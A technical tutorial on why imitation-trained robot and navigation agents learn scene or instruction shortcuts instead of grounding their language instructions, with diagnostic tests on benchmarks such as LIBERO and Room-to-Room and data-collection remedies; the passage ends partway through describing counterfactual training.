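# Training Remedies for Agents That Ignore Their Instructions

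## Why trained agents ignore their instructions

A language-conditioned agent is a policy, meaning a program that chooses actions, based on its current observations and an instruction in ordinary language. Examples include a robot arm told to "put the bowl in the drawer" and a simulated walker that follows a written route description through a building. Engineers usually train such agents on recordings of instructions being carried out. If the recordings from a particular room or table nearly always show the same task, the agent may learn to choose its actions from the scene and make little use of the words. It can still complete its tasks reliably, so the defect stays hidden until someone gives it a new instruction in a familiar scene.

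An agent that ignores its instructions lacks grounding, which means using the instruction together with the current scene to select an action. Grounding differs from instruction sensitivity, which is how much the agent's behaviour changes when the instruction changes and the scene does not. A sensitive agent changes its action when the instruction changes, but the new action may still be wrong.

### Learning by imitation

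Most of these agents learn by imitation, or behavioural cloning. The training set consists of triples: what the agent saw (v), the instruction (l) and the action the demonstrator took (a). The policy, written π(a | v, l), gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the policy's weights until the demonstrated actions become probable. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, a paper on robot policies, write the objective as

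minimise −E[log π(a | v, l)]

which is the average, over all triples, of the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action. Nothing in this loss concerns how the policy arrives at its probabilities. If v alone suffices to predict a, a policy that gives l no weight scores as well as one that depends on it.

Much of the research uses one of two settings. One is vision-and-language navigation (VLN), in which an agent follows a written route description through a building from camera views. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known VLN benchmark, Room-to-Room (R2R). Its simulator is built from 10,800 panoramic views of 90 real buildings. At each photographed viewpoint, the agent can turn, step to a neighbouring viewpoint or stop. Crowd workers wrote 21,567 instructions, three for each of 7,189 paths, with an average length of 29 words.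 One includes the sentence "Turn right when the hallway ends at pictures and table." Every path is the shortest route between its two ends, which later turned out to matter for scoring.

The other setting is manipulation, where the agent is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that outputs motor actions and is built on a pretrained vision-language model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created *LIBERO*, a simulated benchmark of 130 tabletop and household tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations of each task, to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next. Many later researchers use it simply to train and test VLAs.

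| Suite | Tasks | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | Which of two identical bowls the robot must put on a plate, told apart only by location |
| Object | 10 | Which object the robot must pick up and place |
| Goal | 10 | Only the goal; the objects and their arrangement stay the same |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | Objects, layouts and skills together; 90 short tasks and 10 long ones |

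VLA papers usually report results on Spatial, Object, Goal and the ten long tasks, called LIBERO-Long. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), for instance, runs 500 episodes on each.

Liu and colleagues found an early hint that policies may ignore the meaning of their instructions. They gave their policies either a pretrained language model's encoding of the task description or an encoding of a bare task number, and the policies did no better with the descriptions. A policy that treats the description only as a label for the task would produce that result. The evidence is weak, though, because the robots learned tasks one after another and had few chances to benefit from what the descriptions had in common.

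### How researchers score the agents

The simplest measure is success rate. In R2R, an episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still gives 3 metres as the typical threshold. In LIBERO, an episode succeeds when the simulator confirms that every condition on a list holds, such as the bowl being in the drawer.

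Success rate takes no account of detours. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore recommended success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed episode scores 0. A successful one scores

d / max(p, d)

where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average over episodes. An agent that succeeds half the time by the best route gets 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

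Neither number depends on whether the agent followed the route described in the instruction. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an instruction that describes a winding route. An agent that ignores the instruction and walks straight to the goal earns a perfect SPL of 1.0, while one that keeps close to the described route earns 0.17. The problem is hard to notice in R2R because the described route is always the shortest one. Jain and colleagues joined R2R paths end to end to make a new dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), in which the described route averages about 20 metres and the direct one about 10.

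They also proposed a measure of path fidelity, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). It averages how near the agent came to each point on the described route, giving a coverage figure between 0 and 1. The score is then reduced if the agent walked further, or less far, than that coverage would require. In the example, the direct walker scores 0.23 and the faithful one 0.87.

CLS is blind to the order in which the agent visits the points. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, dealt with that by matching the points of the two paths in sequence, choosing the matching with the smallest total distance D. Their score, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), is

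nDTW = exp(−D / (n × t))

where n is the number of points on the described route and t the success threshold. Identical paths score 1. A companion measure, SDTW, is the same number with failed episodes set to 0. When people ranked paths by which one they would want a robot to take, nDTW agreed with them better than CLS did in 162 comparisons and worse in 46.

The choice of measure also affects training, because the measure can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues trained one R4R agent with rewards for approaching the goal. In new buildings, its CLS was 20.4% whether it received the full instruction or only the last five tokens, so it gained nothing measurable from most of the text. Success rates would not have revealed this. An agent trained with CLS as its reward scored 34.6% with the full instruction and 25.3% with the last five tokens.

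Where an agent is tested matters as much as how its success is measured. Anderson, Chang and colleagues asked researchers to report how much exposure an agent has had to the test environment. R2R divides its buildings by this exposure. The 61 training buildings also supply a "seen" validation set, 11 others supply an "unseen" validation set, and 18 more are reserved for the final test. The first neural agent on R2R succeeded in 38.6% of seen episodes and 21.8% of unseen ones. An agent that picked a random heading and walked forward succeeded in 16.3% of the unseen episodes. People succeeded in 86.4% of episodes on the final test.

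In-distribution performance is measured on combinations of instruction and scene like those in training, and held-out performance on combinations or environments absent from training. Placing the agent in an unseen building is one kind of held-out test. It shows whether visual knowledge carries over, but it may not show whether the agent would obey a new instruction in a familiar room. A crossed test checks this directly by pairing instructions with scenes they did not accompany in training.

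Standard LIBERO contains no crossed test because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it uses the same tasks, objects and sentence patterns for training and evaluation. A later variant, LIBERO-PRO, adds two tests. One swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, and the other keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object in it. A policy that replays a training trajectory fails both. Xu and colleagues report that π0, a well-known VLA, averages 94.2% on standard LIBERO and 0% on these two tests.

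### What the instruction adds once the scene is known

Information theory gives a short account of how a policy can do so well on one test and so badly on the other. Let H(l | v) be the entropy of the instruction given the view: the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the instruction for someone who can see the scene. It is 0 if the scene settles the matter and 1 if two instructions remain equally likely. Let H(l | v, a) be the uncertainty left after that person also sees the action. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

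I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a)

The quantity is symmetrical, so it also measures how much the instruction tells about the action once the view is known. Instructions are discrete, and the entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. Dropping the last term therefore gives

I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v)

If the scene fixes the instruction, the right-hand side is 0, and the instruction can add nothing to the prediction of the action.

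Robot datasets come close to this condition because of how people collect them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who repeatedly perform one task in a fixed scene, so that a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". It calls the result information collapse. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an older term, posterior collapse, for a policy that has learned to infer the task from the observation and ignore the language.

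The appendix to *APT* turns the inequality into a statement about training loss. The lowest average loss a full policy can reach is H(a | v, l). For a policy that sees only the scene it is H(a | v). The gap between the two is exactly I(a; l | v). Write L_VLA and L_VA for the two losses, and suppose that H(l | v) is at most some small number ε. Then

L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε

Learning to use language can lower the loss by no more than ε, however capable the network.

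The inequality bounds what training on the data rewards, but it does not prove that a network will end up ignoring its instructions. Xu and colleagues argue separately that gradient descent from random weights tends towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler. This argument is plausible and fits the failures on LIBERO-PRO, but it rests on an assumption about training dynamics that does not follow from the inequality.

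Averaging the training loss over all frames makes the problem worse. Each demonstration pairs many images with one instruction, and the robot needs the instruction only in the first few frames, before its arm starts moving toward an object such as a bowl. After that, the image alone shows which task it is. The early frames decide which task the robot performs, but they contribute only a small share of the average loss.

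Suppose the demonstrations come from two kitchens, one with a red counter and one with a blue counter. Both contain a bowl, a drawer and a stove, and there are two tasks, "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove". Most demonstrations in the red kitchen show the drawer task, and most in the blue kitchen show the stove task. At the first decision, the two tasks need different actions, so the instruction can be identified from the action and H(l | v, a) is 0. The information that the instruction adds about the action, given v, is therefore equal to H(l | v). If the usual task makes up a share q of each kitchen's demonstrations, this is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits. A vision-only policy does best by always choosing the kitchen's usual task.

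| Demonstrations showing the usual task | Information the instruction supplies | Vision-only policy correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% |

At 90%, the vision-only policy would score fairly well on any test drawn from the same mixture, but it would fail every time someone in the red kitchen asked for the stove. The first exceptions add information quickly. One unusual demonstration in a hundred supplies 0.08 bits, and ten in a hundred supply nearly half a bit. A modest number of exceptions can therefore provide a useful training signal, although the formula does not give the number a particular network needs.

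The example depends on the two tasks needing different actions. Varying only the wording does not help. R2R has three instructions for every path, and if each is equally likely, they add log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to H(l | v). But all three require the same actions, so they also add 1.6 bits to H(l | v, a), and the difference between the two does not change. Glossop and colleagues therefore ask for data in which different instructions lead to different actions from similar observations.

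The LIBERO suites differ sharply by this standard. Goal's ten tasks all start from the same arrangement of objects, so at the first frame the instruction can supply up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. In Spatial, Object and Long, according to Lian and colleagues, each scene belongs to one task, so a policy can identify the task from the layout. This is true even of Spatial, whose instructions distinguish two identical bowls by their surroundings. Goal was also the only suite of the four on which Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy collapsed.

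### Early evidence from navigation

Before VLAs existed, navigation researchers found that agents could neglect either their instructions or their images. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained the R2R agent with one input replaced by zeros. Without instructions, the agent still succeeded in 30.6% of episodes in seen buildings, against 38.6% for the full agent, but in unseen buildings it dropped to 13.3%, below the random walker. The effect of removing the images depended on the training method. In unseen buildings, the agent without images beat the full agent, 22.1% to 19.6%, when training kept it on the demonstrated route, but lost, 13.9% to 21.8%, when it practised on its own choices of action. Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, retrained two stronger agents without visual features. In unseen buildings, one rose from 29.0% to 35.2%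 and the other barely changed, from 40.5% to 39.7%. They attributed this partly to the simulator, which offers only a few next steps at each point. If only one left turn is available, an agent can obey "turn left at the couch" without detecting a couch. These agents are obsolete, but their scores had been taken as progress in connecting language to vision.

### Two shortcuts

The failures described so far come from two habits. One is the scene shortcut, in which an agent does the task that usually went with a scene in training, regardless of the instruction. For example, a robot trained on Lian and colleagues' cabinet scenes would be using this shortcut if it opened the cabinet when asked to wipe the door.

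An agent takes an instruction shortcut when it uses the instruction to recall a familiar trajectory or place, whatever the current scene shows. For example, Hu and colleagues suggest that a navigation agent trained on "go down the staircase" in one house may tie the word "staircase" to that particular staircase, and then get lost in a house where the stairs look different.

The information bound explains the scene shortcut but does not rule out the instruction shortcut. In LIBERO-Goal, the instructions carry plenty of information, so a policy has to use them. But the objects are always in nearly the same places, so a policy could succeed by linking each of ten sentences to one remembered movement. Such a policy would have high instruction sensitivity and I(a; l | v) close to the maximum, yet it would still reach for empty space if someone moved the bowl. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* therefore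 includes tests on LIBERO with the target object moved. π0's zero scores on LIBERO-PRO do not by themselves show which shortcut it uses, because a policy that replays the scene's usual movement and one that replays the sentence's usual movement would both fail when objects trade places.

A remedy can change any of five things about training:

- the data, by recording several tasks in each scene so that the scene no longer predicts the instruction
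- the labels, by writing new instructions for recorded scenes and supplying actions to match, as Glossop and colleagues do
- the loss, by adding a term that a policy cannot satisfy without using the instruction
- the inputs, by hiding or weakening the visual details that give the task away
- the initial weights, by starting from a network with useful prior training, as Xu and colleagues do for the part that generates movements

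## Finding out which shortcut the agent uses

The two shortcuts call for opposite repairs. An agent that relies on the scene needs training examples in which one scene goes with several instructions. An agent that uses the instruction to recall a familiar place needs examples in which one instruction goes with several scenes. A low success rate fits either diagnosis, so someone repairing an agent has to separate them first. The shortest procedure has four steps:

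1. Train a vision-only control, or run the existing agent without an instruction.
2. Keep the scene and ask for a different task that is possible in it.
3. Keep the instruction and move the target.
4. In steps 2 and 3, record where the agent goes first as well as whether it succeeds.

### Taking the instruction away

A vision-only control is a copy of the agent trained on the same demonstrations with the instructions masked. Its success rate is an estimate of how much of a test an agent can pass by looking at the scene alone. Lian and colleagues trained such controls for RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, and for LIBERO.

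| Test | Agent trained with instructions | Vision-only control |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Goal's ten tasks share one starting scene, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed in 10% of episodes. The control had about the same success rate.

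If the control scores high, the test cannot show whether an agent follows instructions, and the full agent may still be following them. If the control scores low, an agent that passes must be using the words somehow, though perhaps only as a label for a memorised movement.

Training loss is a poor substitute for running the control. On two collections of real-robot recordings, Lian and colleagues' control reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the agent with instructions. They then ran both in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. The agent with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials, and the control succeeded in almost none.

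It is also possible to estimate the risk before training anything, by counting how many tasks share each starting scene. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, call the resulting quantity scene entropy. It is the H(l | v) of the previous section, with tasks in place of instructions and starting scenes in place of views. If every task has equally many demonstrations, it equals

Σ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s

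where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. The four LIBERO suites together score 0.880 bits. Goal alone contributes 10/40 × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits, so the other thirty tasks contribute almost nothing.

Running the existing agent with a damaged instruction takes less compute than training a control, but the result is harder to interpret. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tried this with π0.5, the successor to π0. Replacing the nouns in the instruction with random ones lowered success on LIBERO-Object only from 98.2% to 96.6%, while replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.9%. The second result shows that the text affects the policy, but not that the policy uses its meaning. An unrelated sentence is unlike anything in the training data and could disrupt the movement for that reason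 alone.

*Restoring linguistic grounding in VLA models via train-free attention recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0, π0.5 and another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, with instructions that contradict the scene and so can't be carried out. The models frequently completed the original LIBERO task anyway. That is a warning sign, but the robot's choice can be compared with a right action only if the new request is feasible.

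### Changing the instruction, then the scene

LIBERO-PRO's two tests provide the remaining steps. Position, which some papers call Swap, exchanges objects without changing the instruction, and Task changes the request in the same scene.

Both shortcuts send the robot to the target's old location, so position alone cannot tell them apart. A new request in an unchanged scene can, provided that three locations differ: where the old task's target is, where the newly requested object was in its own training demonstrations, and where that object is now.

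*Seeing Is Not Reaching* applied this test to six VLAs in the five LIBERO-Object scenes that meet the condition. It gave each policy the training instruction for another object and recorded which object was nearest the gripper when it first closed.

| Policy | Episodes | Old task's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
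| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies mostly used the scene shortcut, and the three π policies mostly used the instruction shortcut. In 1,000 episodes, the gripper closed on the requested object twice. Success rates would have been near zero for all six policies and would not have shown this difference.

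The new request was necessary because the Position test on the same scenes doesn't reveal which shortcut a policy uses. The five policies other than π0.5 closed the gripper where the target had been during training in 796 of 800 episodes, whichever shortcut they used. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 episodes and found the moved object in 42.

How far the objects move also matters. In a separate test on LIBERO-Goal, the researchers moved objects to new positions and left the old ones empty. π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. π0-FAST reached 80%, 50% and 3%, respectively. A policy can evidently adjust a familiar movement for a small displacement, which may make it look grounded, so moves of more than 30 cm are a safer test.

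Recording the first destination also shows whether an agent chose the wrong target or moved clumsily. On the Position version of LIBERO-Spatial, SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of episodes but completed none of them. Training it to pay more attention to the instruction would probably not help much there. For a navigation agent, a comparable measure would be which branch it takes where the old and new routes first separate.

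### What the agent does when it fails

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined failures more closely by running π0.5 through 381 episodes with altered instructions or object positions. An annotator compared the video of each episode with the original task, the requested task and the other training tasks.

| What π0.5 did | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
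| Repeated the original task | 200 | 52% |
| Performed another training task | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Did, or nearly did, what the change required | 101 | 27% |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

The first three rows make up the 69% that Chen and colleagues call retrieval-like. A second annotator labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like in 91% of them. The 69% figure includes episodes with two kinds of change for which the familiar movement could still be correct, such as moving the target by 10 cm. Without those episodes, the retrieval-like share rises to 87% of 291.

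The pattern varied with the training data. On Goal, π0.5 performed a different training task in 44 of 120 episodes. All the Goal tasks share a scene, so the altered words must have caused the switch. On Spatial, each scene belongs to one task, and when the instruction named a new destination, the robot still put the bowl in the original place in all 30 episodes. A diagnosis from one set of tasks therefore may not hold for another, even with the same policy.

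In nine of the 381 episodes, Chen and colleagues swapped the target with another object, then moved the other object 10 cm from the target's old place, without changing the instruction. Each time, π0.5 went for the wrong object and accurately followed it to its shifted position, which shows that a wrong choice need not mean poor vision. Training on slightly displaced objects would exercise the tracking that already worked without correcting the choice of object.

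Jiang and colleagues also asked π0.5 for a different visible object in unchanged LIBERO-Object scenes. The robot headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. This looks like the scene shortcut, whereas *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found mostly the instruction shortcut. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. LIBERO-Object has only two training places for its targets, so the requested object's training place can be where the original target stands. A robot using the instruction shortcut would then pick up the original target and appear to be following the scene.

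Jiang and colleagues found the same preference for the original target on a real robot, where π0.5 headed for it in 80.8% of trials. In simulation, two world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change, each went for the original target in more than 96% of trials.

### Whether the agent can still find the object

Some repairs assume that the agent has the necessary information but fails to act on it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even in policies that reached for another one. However, they read the activity at the instruction's words, which name the object. This shows that the network does not lose the name completely, but it gives little evidence about whether the policy can find the object in the image.

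An experiment in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* comes closer to answering that question. The part of π0.5 that generates actions can get the instruction directly from the words or indirectly from image features that already carry information from the words. The researchers blocked each route in turn during the Position test. They counted a reach only if the moved object was not in another task's training place. The unaltered policy made 29 such reaches in 200 episodes. Blocking the image route cut this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

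π0.5 therefore had some ability to locate the moved object, and the direct effect of the instruction often overrode it. Blocking the direct route in π0 produced no reaches at all. From the outside, both policies went back to the old place, but only π0.5 had a working link between name and object for a remedy to strengthen.

### When the scene cannot give the task away

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark in which looking at the scene is rarely enough. Its 75 training tasks share six kinds of starting scene, which gives a scene entropy of 3.782 bits. The researchers score intent, meaning whether the policy chooses the right object, relation or route, separately from execution. They test each policy at four levels:

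- L0 repeats the training conditions.
- L1 keeps the instruction and swaps the objects' positions.
- L2 keeps the layout and combines familiar words in new ways.
- L3 changes both.

π0.5 clearly needed the instruction. Without it, its average intent score over all levels fell from 55.7% to 12.3%. It still failed to generalise. On tasks that distinguish objects by spatial relations, such as "to the left of", its intent score was 99.1% at L0 and 45.5% at L1. π0 went from 98.2% to 0.0%. Both policies had learned to tell the training instructions apart without reliably learning what the relations meant.

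The levels also help to locate a weakness. On tasks that distinguish objects by colour, size and shape, π0.5 scored 77.5% when objects changed places but 32.4% when familiar words appeared in new combinations. Wording was its main difficulty on these tasks, so more varied layouts alone would probably not be enough. However, the L0 score needs checking first. OpenVLA-OFT scored only 9.8% on the spatial tasks at L0. It had not learned the tasks, so its failures at higher levels are not evidence of a particular shortcut.

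### Faults in the test itself

An error in the evaluation code can make a working agent appear to ignore instructions. Chen and colleagues describe one in LIBERO-PRO. For the Task test, the benchmark writes the new instruction inside each task file, but the released evaluation code takes the instruction from the file's name, which still contains the old wording. The policy receives the old request while the simulator checks for the new goal, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would fail.

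Chen and colleagues corrected this by reading the instruction from inside the file. They then checked the repair with a scripted robot that takes the target's name from the delivered instruction and the object's true position from the simulator. This robot completed 90 of 100 episodes on the Object suite's Task test, where π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. The fault therefore does not explain π0.5's failure.

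The delivery fault does cast doubt on some earlier scores. Xu and colleagues reported 0% for π0 on both the Position and Task tests, whereas *Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured 7.5% on Position and 24.7% on Task, averaged over three suites. The fault could explain a zero on Task but not on Position, where the instruction does not change.

Some test tasks may also be too hard for reasons unrelated to language. None of the ten methods in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* ever succeeded on six of the twenty Goal and Spatial tasks in the Position test, although π0.5 usually reached the target in five of those six. Before blaming the agent, it is worth printing the exact instruction it receives and running a scripted robot on the same episodes.

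### Choosing a remedy

| Observed failure | Likely cause | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The vision-only control does nearly as well as the full agent | The scenes give the task away | Record several tasks in each scene, or add new instructions and matching actions to existing recordings |
| After a new request, the agent repeats the old task | Scene shortcut | The same changes to the data; mismatched-instruction negatives; contrastive or reconstruction objectives; suppression of misleading visual cues |
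| After a new request or a move, the agent goes to the requested object's training place | Instruction shortcut | Demonstrate the same instruction with the objects in clearly different places |
| The agent handles familiar instructions but fails on new combinations of their words | It treats whole sentences as labels | Hard negatives; supervision of sub-instructions and words |
| The agent chooses the right object but does not finish | Weak motor skill, or a flawed test task | More practice of the movement, after checking the task with a scripted robot |
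| The scripted robot fails too | Faulty evaluation | Repair the test before retraining the agent |

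## Collecting and sampling scenes that do not give the task away

The most direct remedy for both shortcuts is to change the combinations of scene and instruction that the policy practises on. The dataset should meet two conditions:

- Every scene appears with several tasks that need different actions, so the scene does not fix the instruction.
- Every instruction appears in several scenes that need different actions, so the instruction does not fix the trajectory.

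Both conditions are necessary. LIBERO-Goal, for example, meets only the first, so a policy can still memorise one movement per sentence.

### Counting tasks in each scene

A table of counts shows where a dataset falls short. This one describes an imaginary set of 300 demonstrations from three kitchens.

| | Bowl in drawer | Bowl on stove | Bowl on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red kitchen | 90 | 10 | 0 |
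| Blue kitchen | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Green kitchen | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The rows show the risk of a scene shortcut. The green kitchen has only the shelf task, so a policy that recognises the kitchen can identify the task without the instruction. The red and blue kitchens have two tasks each, but in each kitchen one task makes up 90% of the demonstrations, so the instruction adds only 0.47 bits of information. Across all 300 demonstrations, the instruction adds an average of 0.31 bits.

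The columns show the risk of an instruction shortcut. The shelf task appears in one kitchen. The drawer task appears in two, but this helps only if the drawers are in different places relative to the robot. If both are on its left, the same memorised movement works in both kitchens. For this reason, the target's position is worth recording next to each count.

A "scene" should include anything visible that could identify the task, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the other objects on the table. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that each target in LIBERO-Object comes with its own set of distractors. A policy could recognise the task from those alone. Tabulating each suspicious feature separately against the task will reveal such links.

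Changing how often training draws each demonstration can correct the skewed rows. A simple rule is to pick a kitchen at random, then one of the tasks recorded there, then a demonstration of that task. Each of the ten stove demonstrations from the red kitchen then comes up nine times as often as each of the ninety drawer demonstrations. The instruction now supplies 1 bit in the red and blue kitchens, and the average rises to 0.67 bits. But the policy sees the same ten recordings over and over and may memorise their details.

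Weighting cannot help with the green kitchen, which has only one task to draw from. Two new sets of recordings, the drawer task in the green kitchen and the shelf task in the red one, would give every row and column of the table at least two entries. Under the same sampling rule, the average would then be 1.20 bits.

Few studies have directly tested this kind of reweighting, but Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, found that the mixture can matter a great deal. They designed new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, without moving any objects, and recorded scripted demonstrations of some of them. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on five of the new tasks and one official task, its success rate on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they trained it on the same five tasks plus all 40 official ones, it reached only 4%. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps, so the second included much less training on each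 new task.

Sampling the new tasks more often might have prevented the drop, but Hou and Zhao did not test this in any of their five training configurations. The proportion of new tasks is probably not the only problem, because a policy trained on 16 new tasks and no official ones succeeded in 6.2% of episodes on those 16 tasks.

### Choosing which gaps to fill

Filling every cell soon becomes impractical. Ten objects, ten positions and ten backgrounds make 1,000 combinations, although about 30 changes to the set-up cover each object, position and background at least once. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie et al., 2024) therefore examines whether a policy can handle the combinations missing from its training data. One of the paper's collection patterns, Stair, changes one feature at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

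On a real robot, a policy trained on data from such a pattern succeeded in 59 of 90 settings with unseen combinations, while a policy trained on the same amount of data without deliberate variation succeeded in 22. Leaving earlier robot data out of training cut the 59 successes to 28. The study is only indirect evidence about language, since it varied things like table height and specified the task as a goal state.

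Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, tested a similar idea with instructions. Each of their three real-robot tasks had 16 instructions, which combined four values of one feature, such as a bun's colour, with four of another, such as its location. They recorded 100 demonstrations per task and compared ways of distributing them over the 4 × 4 grid. Robots trained with their own pattern, which fills one column and two neighbouring diagonals, succeeded in 54% to 67% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 38% to 50% for randomly chosen cells. On the bun task, the pattern even beat filling the whole grid, probably because spreading 100 demonstrations over 16 instructions left too few for each.

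The column depends on which kind of word policies tend to neglect. Qi and colleagues trained policies on data in which two features always went together, such as every star being blue and every cup red. They then asked for a blue cup when the only objects were a blue star and a red cup. A policy that reached for the star was following the colour. Across six policies, colour ranked first or joint first among the features they followed, while verbs and sizes usually ranked near the bottom. Demonstrations that vary the verb or the size should help more than ones that vary the colour. But this did not always work. In a simulated test of verbs and sizes with π0.5, the chosen pattern gave 51% success and random cells gave 68%.

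Whether a policy can fill in missing cells depends on the features. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) reports that policies recombined some features successfully but not others, and recommends checking before relying on recombination. An easy check is to record a few of the cells that the plan leaves empty and use them only for testing. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) offers another way to set priorities, which is to estimate how performance improves with additional data on each feature, extrapolate the curves, and spend the remaining budget where the predicted gain is largest.

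### Variety within datasets and overlap between them

Large robot datasets usually combine many smaller ones from different laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes. Most parts had little internal variety, and they barely overlapped with one another, which the researchers call fragmentation. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one part. In such a collection, the camera angle or background would show which part an episode came from, and so narrow down the task.

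Xing and colleagues worked out how strong this clue is in a simple case. Let u be the task and w an irrelevant feature, such as the viewpoint. Suppose that two equally large datasets have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each dataset the task and the viewpoint are independent. Then

2 I(u; w) / (H(u) + H(w)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where I(u; w) is the information that the viewpoint gives about the task, and C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the ratio is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each, C is 4 and the ratio is 0.5.

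The ratio falls because the task and the viewpoint each vary more. I(u; w) is 1 bit in both cases, since any viewpoint still identifies the dataset. Adding variety within separate datasets therefore lowers the ratio, but the clue remains unless the datasets overlap.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the viewpoint can reveal about the task when datasets overlap. The limit reaches zero when every task and viewpoint occurs in both datasets. It does not hold in general, because it ignores how often each task and viewpoint occurs. Suppose that one dataset has 90% drawer tasks and 90% left-camera views, and the other has 90% stove tasks and 90% right-camera views. Both datasets contain both tasks and both views, so the limit is zero, but the viewpoint still gives 0.32 bits of information about the task. The proportions also have to be similar, and reweighting can help with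 this.

The researchers tested the effects of variety and overlap on LIBERO-Spatial, with one of its two bowls removed. They built two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions. Then they ran a crossed test, in which the robot saw one set's bowl positions from the other set's angles. Widening the ranges of angles, or moving them closer together, reduced the shortcut in all three policies. Adding more bowl positions and instructions helped the two policies that received language but not the one that had only images. The shortcut weakened before success rates rose from zero, so a remedy may be working before the success rate improves.

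More variety can also make things worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one policy's success on the crossed test fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified exactly one task.

A small experiment on a real robot arm shows that little overlap may be needed. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed only from the left, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, filmed only from the right. Both bags were always on the table. They then swapped the camera views. In another version, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides.

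| | Tissue bag | Snack bag | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left camera | 20 | 0 | added |
| Right camera | 0 | 20 | added |

Human judges scored each trial from 0, for no sign of the shortcut, to 1, for a clear shortcut.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with exchanged views |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With the third object | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

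Adding the third object solved the problem even though the two original gaps in the table stayed empty. Apparently the policy learned from one object that the viewpoint did not determine the task, and applied this to the others. But each condition had only ten trials, and the experiment did not test whether an equal number of extra demonstrations of the old kind would have worked as well.

### Building scenes that need a different action

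A third object filmed from both sides stops the viewpoint from fixing the task. Chen and colleagues worked on the other condition, having found that π0.5 mostly repeated familiar movements when its instruction or scene changed. Their method, equivariant counterfactual training (ECT), pairs each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but a different scene and a different correct action. In simulation, they construct the second demonstration from the first:

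1. Reflect the objects' positions across the table, or shift some of them, while leaving the robot where it is.
2. Apply the same change to the path of the robot's gripper.
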